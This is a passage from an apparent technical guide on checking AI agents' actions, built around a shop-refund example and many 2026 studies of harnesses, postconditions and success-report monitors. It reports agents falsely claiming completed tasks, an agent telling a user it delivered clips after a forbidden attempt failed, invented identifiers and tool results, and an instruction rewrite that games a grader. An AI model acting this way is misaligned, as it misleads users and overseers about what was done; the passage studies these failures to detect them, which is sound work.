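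A silent error can also spoil a lot of later work. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by agents working through typed commands, most of them using 2025 models. The median run made its decisive error at step 7, but the first visible sign came at around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder with a command that failed and printed nothing. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder and got its first error message 21 steps after the mistake.

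### Checking commands against the installed tools

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. A command names a tool and often adds options, as in `grep --colour`, which searches text and highlights the matches. A model can easily write an option that belongs to another version of the tool or doesn't exist. Althoubi's checker examines each command before it runs:

1. The shell's own parser tests the grammar without executing anything.
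2. A lookup tests whether the named tool is installed on the machine.
3. A program compares each option with a list extracted from the tool's help text. If it can't extract a list, it lets the command through.

Althoubi tested the checker on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. One fifth were valid commands from a human-written collection. The rest were altered copies, split equally among four kinds of error: missing tools, broken grammar, invalid long options (such as `--colour`) and invalid short options (such as `-n`).

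| Checks in use | Invalid commands caught | False alarms on valid commands |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and tool | 50.0% | 0% |
| Grammar, tool and long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All, but abstaining on doubtful options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks were bound to catch every command with broken grammar or a missing tool, and did, because Althoubi had used the same parser and lookup to confirm that those commands were invalid. All 198 false alarms came from the third check and involved real options missing from the extracted lists, as can happen with the British spelling in `--colour`.

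The last row of the table comes from ignoring options with one dash and several letters, such as `-rn`, which may be one option or two run together. A check that ignores these options would miss real errors in them. The table shows no such misses because none of the invalid commands tested contained an option of that form.

### When most commands are valid

Because four fifths of the test commands were invalid, 97.5% of the full checker's alarms were correct. An agent's commands are mostly valid, which changes the picture. Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 commands and 50 are invalid. The full checker catches $50 \times 0.958 \approx 48$ of them and raises $950 \times 0.10 = 95$ false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is correct is

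$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.958}{0.05 \times 0.958 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.34.$$

Abstaining on doubtful options reduces the false alarms to about 67, still more than the true ones. The real share of invalid commands may be far below 5%. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, measured failures from malformed commands, missing tools, bad arguments and similar causes for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four benchmarks, and the rate rounded to 0.0% on each. If one command in 2,000 were invalid, the full checker would raise about 200 false alarms for every true one. Many of the invalid commands would also have produced an error message without the checker.

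The checks for grammar and missing tools can therefore block a command, because one that fails them usually can't run as written. The checker should let through exceptions, such as user-defined shortcuts that the lookup misses. The options check should only warn. In the example with 50 invalid commands, it raises all 95 false alarms but only about 23 of the 48 true ones, so about four out of five of its alarms would be wrong.

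Agents often ignore warnings. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested this with database counts that were wrong, for instance because the database had ignored part of the query. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of these cases without protection, 70.1% when the software attached a warning to the count, and 1.7% when it withheld the count. Warnings helped some newer models more than others, cutting GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% but GPT-5.6 Terra's only from 62.3% to 53.9%.

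Withholding the count mostly led the open-weight models to abstain, and their share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. That drop is acceptable for a refund. If an uncertain check flags a payment, the software should hold the payment for a staff member instead of adding a warning to the agent's context.

Dip and colleagues also suggest a way to decide when a check is reliable enough to block an action. They estimate the check's false-alarm rate as $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of correct examples on which it has held, and let it block only if the estimate is 1% or less. A check learned from examples would therefore need to hold on at least 98 correct examples, without exception. None of their learned checks had that many examples, so only the checks that must hold for any correct database could block.

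### Quoting the text or giving its position

An agent that edits a file has to specify where the change goes. Suppose the shop's agent reads the returns page, finds the restocking fee on line 12 and prepares a correction. Before the agent saves it, a colleague adds a line at the top of the page. An instruction to replace line 12 now overwrites whatever has moved there, perhaps the 30-day rule, and leaves the old fee on line 13. An instruction to replace the sentence "We deduct a 10% restocking fee from the order price" still changes the right line. If the colleague has reworded that sentence, the edit fails and the agent has to read the page again.

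Althoubi measured this difference with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Each edit had a predetermined correct result, so a program could detect any edit made in the wrong place. Althoubi expressed the edits in several formats and simulated changes made to the files after the agent had read them, such as added lines or different indentation.

| How the edit finds its place | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file changed | Silently wrong, file changed |
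|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Most similar text | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Quotation that includes the surrounding lines | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

Edits by line number worked perfectly until the file changed. When the lines shifted by one, these edits corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error. Edits that identified a function by name replaced a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even in unchanged files.

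Exact quotation often failed once the file had changed, but never silently. Accepting the most similar text made most of those edits succeed but introduced some silent errors, and the silent error rate rose to 39% for edits that changed several places at once. With exact quotation, taking the first match when the quoted text appeared twice produced silent errors in 2.0% of cases, so the software should refuse such edits and ask for a longer quotation.

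Althoubi combined these lessons in a tool that requires a minimum amount of quoted text and tries an exact match first. If that fails, it accepts similar text only if the similarity score is at least 0.90 and beats the next best candidate's by 0.20. The tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it also rejected many edits that would have worked. It applied 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the method that takes the most similar text.

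Software can also make an action depend on the current state of a record. The shop's software can send the payment system a request to refund order 4471 that takes effect only if the order still shows a price of $240 and no earlier refund. If a colleague has paid the refund in the meantime, the system rejects the request and doesn't pay it again. This is safer than reading the order just before acting, because the record can still change between the read and the payment.

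### Compiling written rules into checks

Suppose the model requests a refund of $240 on order 4471, but the shop's policy allows only $216. The request passes all the checks above because it is well formed and the order exists. To block it, someone has to write the policy as a program.

Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built software that does this for an assistant in a car. Such software is called a harness: it surrounds the model and runs its tool calls. They entered it in a competition based on *CAR-bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated driver and controls windows, climate and navigation under a written policy. One rule requires the agent to close any window that is more than 20% open when it switches on the air conditioning. The harness handles the rule as follows:

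1. A language model translates the policy into separate rules at the start of the first conversation. Where it can, it gives a rule an executable form. For this one, the trigger is a call to switch on the air conditioning, the data to fetch are the window positions, the condition is "above 20", and the required action is to close that window.

2. The agent drafts its next actions, which don't run yet. The harness checks that every identifier in them, such as the code for a destination, has appeared in an earlier tool result. The agent can copy identifiers but can't invent them.

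3. The harness calculates the state that the draft would produce. It starts from the latest reading and applies, in order, any actions since then and the ones in the draft. It marks a value as unknown if it can't predict the effect.

4. It works out which actions the rules require in that projected state $\hat{s}$ and removes those the agent has already taken or included:

$$\text{missing} = \text{required}(\hat{s}) \setminus (\text{done} \cup \text{drafted})$$

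5. If anything is missing or wrong, the harness returns the draft with the exact calls to add, and the agent revises it. The number of rounds is limited.

Suppose the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open and the draft only switches on the air conditioning. The harness prompts the agent to add two calls that close the first two windows, which are above the limit. If the draft also opens every window to 50%, all four would end up above the limit, so the harness prompts the agent to close all four. Checking only the current positions would have missed the last two.

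Checking against the projected state would also keep the shop from paying a refund twice. If a draft contains the same $216 refund twice, each call looks valid against an order record that shows no refund. If the software applies the first call to a copy of the record and checks the second against that copy, the second fails.

The identifier check guards against invented data, a common fault in weaker models. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that this was the main rule violation when two small models worked for a simulated retailer. In one case, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, and the system accepted it. The shop's refund tool should accept only an order number that came from a lookup of the customer's own account.

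### What the rule checks achieved

The competition had 30 hidden tasks, and each agent tried every task three times. The table compares the harness, which used Claude Opus 4.8, with the organizers' baseline agent.

| | In-car harness | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed at least once | 24 (80.0%) | 20 (66.7%) |
| Tasks passed all three times | 16 (53.3%) | 15 (50.0%) |
| Tokens per try | 362,000 | 82,000 |
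| Time per turn | 19.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The second row matters most for a car or a shop, and there the harness gained one task while using more than four times as many tokens. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, because the baseline is a different agent, not the same one with its checks switched off. Bouchekir and colleagues say the gain is small because the model writes a different draft each time and the checks do nothing when no compiled rule covers the task.

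Another entry in the competition, described in *Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026), put the rules inside the tools. For example, the tool that opens a window checks whether the air conditioning is on, so enforcing that rule doesn't depend on the model. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, this agent passed 18 of the 30 tasks all three times, against 4 for a baseline using the same model. The agent's design differed in other ways too, so the whole gain can't be credited to the rules. But the runner-up passed only 15 tasks all three times, even though both agents succeeded in 57 of 90 tries. This fits Matveev's view that rules in code mainly make an agent more consistent.

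Reddy and colleagues put four checks in front of the airline's tools, and GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of it came from one check, on whether a reservation qualified for cancellation. Across several experiments, that check blocked 161 actions, all correctly. A check on baggage allowances blocked 42 actions, 40 of which the agent should have taken. A program enforces a rule even if it is badly written, so the shop needs to review what each check blocks. Similar checks brought no benefit with a simulated retailer whose tools already refused forbidden requests. If the shop can change its refund tool, it should put the rules in the tool itself.

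Translating the rules is the weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. The in-car harness discards a compiled action if it can't validate the arguments, but this won't catch a rule that is valid but incorrect, such as a return window of 20 days instead of 30. The shop should test each rule on cases with known answers. For an order delivered on 20 May, the tool should accept a return on 19 June and reject one on 20 June, and it should pay $216 but not $240.

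### Valid actions that nobody wanted

An agent can obey every rule and still fail its task. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model translate written policies into formal rules, then spent a few hours on each set of tasks checking and correcting the rules. One rule required any refund amount to come from a reservation lookup. Their system checked each tool call against the rules and blocked any that broke one, and no agent violated a rule in any of the 207 tasks. Even so, GPT-5.4-mini completed only 35.1% of the retail tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4%.

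After a block, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task. The small models that Sah and colleagues tested rarely found one, and some repeated the rejected action. SOTERIA reduces this problem by having the agent prepare a plan and checking it against the rules before any tool runs. If the system later blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another route. A refund tool could at least return "The policy allows $216 for this order" instead of "Refund refused".

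Checking an action against the order record can't show whether it is what the customer wanted. Suppose a customer has two recent $240 orders and asks to return the lamp, but the agent refunds the other order. The order number came from her account, the return is in time, the amount is $216 and there was no earlier refund, so every check passes. The checks would also pass if she had only asked how much she would get back and the agent issued the refund. Similarly, the failed folder command in the GPT-5 run was valid as written, so it would have passed a check of its grammar and options.

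Models often act too soon on unclear requests. *CAR-bench* reports that, as a result, even leading models passed fewer than half of its ambiguous tasks consistently. The in-car harness did worst on these tasks too, passing 4 of 10 on all three tries. Its code can check that the agent asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether the question was needed, so a second language model has to judge that.

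The shop can avoid that judgement for refunds by always showing the customer the order and the amount before submitting the refund. Her approval confirms which refund she wants, but the payment may still fail, so the agent also has to check the payment system afterwards.

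## Confirming in the live system that the action took place

The customer approves a refund for the lamp, and the agent writes, "Your refund of $216 has been processed." If the payment system shows no such refund, this is a false success, which means the agent reports that a task is done when the system state (what the live system actually contains) shows that it isn't. A false success can do more harm than an error message because nobody has a reason to look further. The customer stops asking, the shop closes her request, and she may not notice the missing money until her next card statement. Smyth and colleagues concluded from tests with unread files that an agent's final report is not reliable evidence of what it did, and the same is true of refunds.

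### How often agents report success after failing

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success mainly with tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test looks up and changes records through tools. A program then compares the final state with the one a correct outcome would have produced, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

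The study used 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failed runs by searching their closing messages for claims of success, such as "has been cancelled", or admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". In a sample of 200, human labels matched this sorting 91.5% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

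| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state independently. A customer who sees that the phone still doesn't work is unlikely to accept that the agent has fixed it, which might explain the low rate. Advani doesn't draw that conclusion, because telecom is the only such domain, had just 15 false successes, and differs from the others in other ways.

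False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It tended to reason that the action should have worked and then conclude that it had, without checking.

Advani also used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. AppWorld agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani did not need to interpret their wording. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The models were much older, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and the figure leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. It is therefore weak evidence of how often current agents record success after failing.

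Newer agents still claim success on tasks they have failed, at rates that depend heavily on the task and the software around the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed on a benchmark of command-line work. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in all 35 it claimed to have verified every requirement. On robot tasks, *RUIBench* (2026) found that Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which also uses robot tasks, reports much lower rates: 15.0% for Astra, and 34.2% and 26.8% for Opus in two set-ups. Its agents had to state explicitly whether they had succeeded, which may have lowered the rates.

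### Why the transcript is weak evidence

A company might ask an LLM judge to read each conversation and decide whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tau2-bench and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the pair correctly scores 1.

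The highest score any judge reached with any prompt was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's closing message was hidden from it. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, so missing information about the task wasn't the main problem. The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence that the agent had completed the task, whether or not it had. On AppWorld, where they saw only a list of the agent's calls, the best score was 0.54.

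Simple classifiers did better. One that counted words and word pairs in the closing message scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen in training, and one that used the sequence of calls scored 0.95 on AppWorld. The tau2-bench score is more relevant to a shop because that test compared false successes with real ones. The AppWorld data contained only failed runs, so the classifier was separating false successes from admitted failures, which a program can do by reading the status the agent recorded.

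Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison isn't fair to the judge. The share of false successes in each test set follows from the published figures:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{share flagged} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

This gives $0.10 \times 0.50 / 0.72 \approx 7\%$ for the classifier's test and $0.10 \times 0.58 / 0.13 \approx 45\%$ for the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC is the better comparison because it doesn't depend on this share, and the classifier still scores higher on it.

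The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, but half of its alarms in that test were false. Its AUROC also dropped to 0.67–0.70 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani recommends using it to choose conversations for review and checking the system state directly when the stakes are high. The shop can easily look up a refund, so it has little reason to guess from the wording whether one took place.

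### Stating what must be true afterwards

A postcondition is a statement about the system state that must be true if an action succeeded. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use the example of an agent that records an invoice. A fault partway through can leave a row with an invoice number but no amount. A check that the row exists would pass this half-written record. Their postcondition $C$ tests the fields as well:

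$$C(s') = [\text{row exists}] \land [\text{row.id} = a.\text{id}] \land [\text{row.amount} = a.\text{amount}]$$

Here $s'$ is the system state after the action, $a$ is the action the agent requested, and $\land$ means "and". The half-written record fails this postcondition because its amount doesn't match. But the task also requires the agent to set the record's status to "RECORDED", which the postcondition doesn't test.

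The formula also compares the amount in the row with the amount the agent asked for. If the shop's agent asks for a refund of $240 when the correct amount is $216, and the payment system pays $240, this check passes. The shop should instead compare the payment with an amount its own code calculates from the order and the policy. A suitable postcondition is that order 4471 has exactly one refund, for $216, to the card used for the order, and that the payment system lists it as completed. "Exactly one" matters because two refunds of $216 would each pass a check on the amount.

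Even when each action is checked separately, the task as a whole still needs checking. In one *RUIBench* experiment, software told the agent whenever a robot action failed. The agent still claimed completion in 81.2% of failed attempts at the task, down from 87.5%. Automatically retrying failed actions lowered that share to 75.0%, but the robots didn't complete any more tasks.

### When a timeout hides a completed payment

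Suppose the shop's software requests the refund and gets no reply within ten seconds. The payment system may never have received the request, or it may have paid the $216 and lost the connection before replying. Many agents try again after an error, which pays the customer twice if the first request went through.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of software around the tool, that checks before it retries. It also attaches an idempotency key to each request. This is a label that identifies one intended action, and a payment system that supports such keys carries out requests with the same key only once. Adapted to the refund, the procedure is as follows:

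1. The software creates a key from the order number and the return number, then sends the request for $216 with that key.
2. If the payment system clearly refuses, the software reports the refusal to the agent and doesn't retry.
3. If the reply is missing or unclear, the software waits briefly and looks up the refunds on order 4471. This only reads the record, so repeating it is safe.
4. If the postcondition holds, the refund is complete and the software doesn't send the request again.
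5. If the lookup is inconclusive, perhaps because the payment system is still unreachable, the software waits longer and looks again.
6. If the lookup shows that there is no refund, the software sends the request again with the same key, then returns to step 3.
7. When the software reaches its limit on attempts, it gives the case to a member of staff and marks the refund as "unknown".

The published version returns "failure" at the last step, but a payment that nobody could look up may still have gone through. It also accepts a plain "success" reply without checking the postcondition, although the researchers note that a system can report success after completing only part of an action. For a refund, the lookup should follow every reply except a clear refusal.

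The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with the small model Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They injected timeouts, delayed updates, half-finished writes and conflicting changes at three frequencies. At the highest, the probability of a timeout was 35%. The figures below each come from 25 runs and are given first for an agent that retried without checking, then for the agent with the wrapper.

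| Task | Faults | Task completed | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

The wrapper greatly reduced duplicates, but at the highest fault level one in five runs still had a duplicate. These runs were counted as completed, so the completion test evidently didn't rule out every duplicate.

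The paper doesn't explain why duplicates remained when the wrapper used keys. One possible reason is that the wrapper builds each key partly from the request time, so an agent that repeats a call later could get a new key. A key made from the order and return numbers would stay the same.

Another experiment tested retrying and checking, alone and together. An agent that retried without checking completed about 58% of tasks and duplicated an action in about 42% of runs. One that checked and never retried completed 80% of tasks and duplicated an action in 20% of runs, and one that checked and then retried completed 72% and duplicated an action in 28%. The difference between the last two could be chance, but most of the benefit came from checking. If the shop's payment system doesn't support idempotency keys, it may be safer to check and then call a member of staff than to retry automatically.

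### A checker that never sees the agent's account

A program can test a postcondition for a refund because every refund has the same form. Office tasks vary too much for anyone to write a separate program for each one. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general alternative for an agent that works with desktop files and applications. When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate model checks the result. That model receives the original task and can inspect the computer, but it can't edit files and never receives the agent's messages, plan or justification for declaring the task done. A confident report therefore can't influence its verdict the way it influenced the verdicts of Advani's judges.

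The checker must also find its evidence in the file or application that the task names. In one case, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder listed all 14, but the calendar contained only 8, so the checker rejected the result. After a rejection, the agent tries to fix the fault, for up to three rounds.

The researchers tested StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 long tasks in the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. The agent fully completed 26.9% of the tasks with the checker and 23.1% without it, a difference of four tasks. Counting partial credit, its average score was 61.6% with the checker and 57.5% without it.

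The checker was right in 8 of its 9 final rejections, but it also passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. The researchers judged that a check for missing, unsaved or misplaced work could have caught only 14 of those. Most of the others contained wrong values or errors of reasoning. The checker can sometimes find a wrong value, as when it traced one of 40 sales records to an outdated source. More often, it read the same sources as the agent, interpreted them the same way and reached the same wrong answer.

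In the shop example, this kind of checker would detect that the refund was missing or had been applied to the wrong order. But if it left out the restocking fee, as the agent did, it would wrongly approve a refund of $240.

Checking the same evidence again can expose false claims. In an analysis of 23 robot tasks, *RUIBench* gave a separate judge only the last images the agent had received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again.

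### Comparing the message with signed records

The refund may be correct in the payment system while the agent's message about it is wrong. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two agents that had to deliver audio clips and report on the delivery. Both first tried a route they had no permission to use, and the tool rejected the attempt. One agent admitted this, but the other told the user that it had delivered the clips. Both later completed the delivery by an approved route, and a program that checked only the final state gave both a full score.

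*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes comparing the message with a signed receipt for every tool call. The software that runs the tools creates each receipt and signs it with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, digital fingerprints of the input and output, and key facts from the output, such as the number of results.

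The model tags each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it and marks whether the claim comes directly from the tool's output or is an inference. A program then compares the claims with the receipts. If the model writes "I have refunded $216" and there is no receipt from the refund tool, the program can stop the message. If the receipt records a refund of $240, the program can report the mismatch.

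Basu tested the system on 1,200 answers with errors inserted and 600 correct ones, in four languages. It caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The table gives the detection rate by type of error.

| Error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
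| A wrong fact from the output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Errors that a researcher inserts are probably easier to detect than natural ones. Models also have to supply the tags themselves, and they did so in only about 85–92% of answers. A receipt records what the tool returned, even if that was false. If the refund tool returns "ok" without paying anything, the receipt is valid and the agent's message matches it. Besides checking the message against the receipt, the shop needs to check the payment record to confirm that the refund was paid.

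### Results from tools that never ran

Agents sometimes report results from tool calls that never took place. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent attributed a result to a tool when no tool had run. GPT-4o never did this, while Gemini-2.0-Flash did it in 38.5% of runs. The true rates are probably higher, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge found.

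The software around the models caused much of the problem. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which proprietary models executed no tool. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its built-in method for calling tools. A shop can prevent skipped calls by stopping the model's reply as soon as the model requests a refund and letting it continue only once the payment system has responded.

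Scoring these answers by their wording can hide the problem. A method that looked for words from a reference text gave Gemini-2.0-Flash 63.4% for accuracy, while a program that checked the calls, the resulting state and the reported values gave it 5.6% on the same runs. Human labels had a similar weakness when people saw only a description of the task. The program disagreed with the majority of three annotators on 18 answers. The tool records supported the program on 16 of them, and the other two were ambiguous.

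### Real work, wrongly described

Most false reports by coding agents describe work that really happened. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim about it in 162 reports (37.24%).

To find out what goes wrong, they also studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what the work achieved. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, sent the result to a code repository and reported "Done." But it had sent the changes to the wrong branch, so the pull request the user wanted to update hadn't changed. Another agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy". It had run a health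 check, but on the older version, which was still running.

The shop's agent could make the same mistake by citing a completed $216 refund on the customer's other order as proof. A check has to match the order and the particular request as well as the amount. Correcting such reports in the programming cases took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent, although half of the cases took less than six minutes.

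The researchers built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the work records. Its instructions list the kinds of error found in the earlier cases. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was told only to find unfaithful claims in the report, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

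These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. The coding detector used a newer model and checked specific claims against detailed records, while Advani's judges gave one verdict on a whole run. Together, the tests suggest that an LLM judge can be useful when it has a precise claim and a relevant record to check it against.

### When the check itself goes wrong

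The agent shouldn't decide whether a check has passed. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) examined 21 false reports of completion from an experiment in which nothing in the system was faulty. The agent had read something back in all but one. In six, it looked for the result, found nothing, and reported completion anyway.

In that paper's system, a program makes the decision and allows for delayed visibility, the lag before a saved change appears. The program watches the system state for 30 seconds. If the expected result doesn't appear, it can wait longer or send the agent back to work, for up to three rounds and about two minutes in total. A single check when the agent reported gave a different verdict in only 1 of 56 runs without faults. Some payment systems update more slowly, so the shop should measure the delay in its own system before setting a limit. If the limit is too short,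 the software will treat a completed refund as missing and may send it again.

The lookup can also return bad data. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, check each tool result against rules that software learns from normal runs or takes from published data formats. A rule might require prices to be positive or an order's status to be one of a known set. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor adds a note describing the problem and listing other tools the agent could try, but it doesn't block anything.

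The monitor raised the share of tasks that four models completed from 10.9% to 28.1% when tool results contained planted faults. The notes didn't improve completion without the list of tools, and restoring the list raised it by 11.4 percentage points. This fits the earlier finding that agents often ignore a warning on its own. If the shop's refund lookup returns a negative amount, the note should direct the agent to another way of finding the payment.

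The monitor is weaker against errors that look normal. It detected only about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. With one of the models, it caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 errors hidden in plausible text.

People have to write postconditions by hand for each kind of action, and they make mistakes. Gurram found that the expected tool calls stored with the benchmark contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, or 38%, for instance by naming a different product. A faulty program generated those calls, but a person could just as easily copy the 14-day limit into a check on the current policy. As with its policy rules, the shop should test each postcondition, using records that ought to fail, such as one with no refund, one with a refund of $240 and one with two refunds of $216. A check of the final record also can't show whether the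 agent followed the right procedure.

The shop can't check some effects of an action in its own systems. It can confirm from its mail system that a message left the outbox, but not that the customer read it. It can confirm from its payment system that it issued the refund, but the credit to her card appears only in her bank's records. The agent should claim no more than the shop's records show. It can tell her, "Our payment system shows that we issued a refund of $216 to your card on 8 June," but it shouldn't say that the money has arrived.

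## Spreadsheets: checking numbers against the workbook

The payment system can confirm a single refund, but a manager who wants June's total usually gets it from a workbook (a spreadsheet file with one or more sheets). A workbook is a good test of grounding because it holds the inputs and formulas as well as the results, so anyone can recalculate a number that an agent gives.

Suppose the shop asks an agent for a workbook on June's returns. The agent lists 50 returned orders whose prices add up to $12,000, puts the 10% restocking fee in its own cell, and reports that refunds totaled $10,800.

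### Formulas and typed-in numbers

A cell that displays $10,800 might contain the formula `=B53*(1-B1)`, where B53 is the total price and B1 is the fee, or it might contain just the number 10800. If the shop raises its fee to 15%, the formula gives $10,200, but the typed-in number stays at $10,800. A formula such as `=B53*0.9` updates when an order is added but not when the fee changes.

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) gave agents complete financial modelling tasks and found that ChatGPT Pro and the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT tended to type in numbers instead of using formulas. The numbers were usually right. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web version pasted in correct results that it had calculated elsewhere, so a reviewer couldn't see how it got them. In another task, it added up the wrong set of quarters but still got the expected value,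 because the quarterly figures were close together. Comparing values with an answer key would have missed both faults.

Some tests even reward typed-in numbers over formulas. Many agents write workbooks with openpyxl, a programming library that saves formulas without calculating them. *CUA-Gym* (2026) warns that a program reading a file with openpyxl gets either the formula's text or the last result a spreadsheet program stored. A file newly written by openpyxl has no stored results, so a grader that reads only those results treats a correct formula as a blank cell.

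In *SkillSpec*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite an agent's instructions and keep the changes that raised its test score. One rewrite told the agent to calculate each result in Python and save the bare value, even if the user had asked for a formula. The score rose from 33.3% to 75.0%, though the rewrite also told the agent to reopen the file and look for blanks, which probably helped. Saving bare values instead of formulas is bad advice for a workbook people will keep using. *Skill Transfer* (2026) includes the opposite instruction, to write formulas whenever the workbook should update with its source cells, then confirm that the cells contain formulas.

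Even a cell with a formula can display a number that the formula didn't produce. *SkillFlow* (2026) describes a script that calculates the expected results in Python and inserts them into the file as the formulas' stored results. If the script's result differs from the formula's, the cell shows the script's number until someone recalculates the workbook. *SheetAlign* (2026) addresses this by recalculating every workbook in Excel before grading, but it compares only values, so a correct number typed in place of a formula still passes.

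### Building a workbook from scratch

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) introduces MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks written by finance experts. Each task gives the agent a workbook with instructions, assumptions and a sheet of blank questions. The agent has to design and build the financial model that answers them, and the benchmark doesn't accept typed-in numerical answers. The experts estimate that the longest task would take 33 hours for a modeller with at least three years' experience.

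The benchmark has 129 quality criteria, and between 105 and 126 of them apply to each task. The most important criterion fails if any answer is wrong or missing. Others concern whether formulas refer to input cells, whether the spreadsheet model still works after a large change in its inputs, and whether negative numbers appear in parentheses. The agents received house standards that explained the conventions but not the criteria. Fixed rules graded 20 of the criteria, and an LLM judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol graded the other 109.

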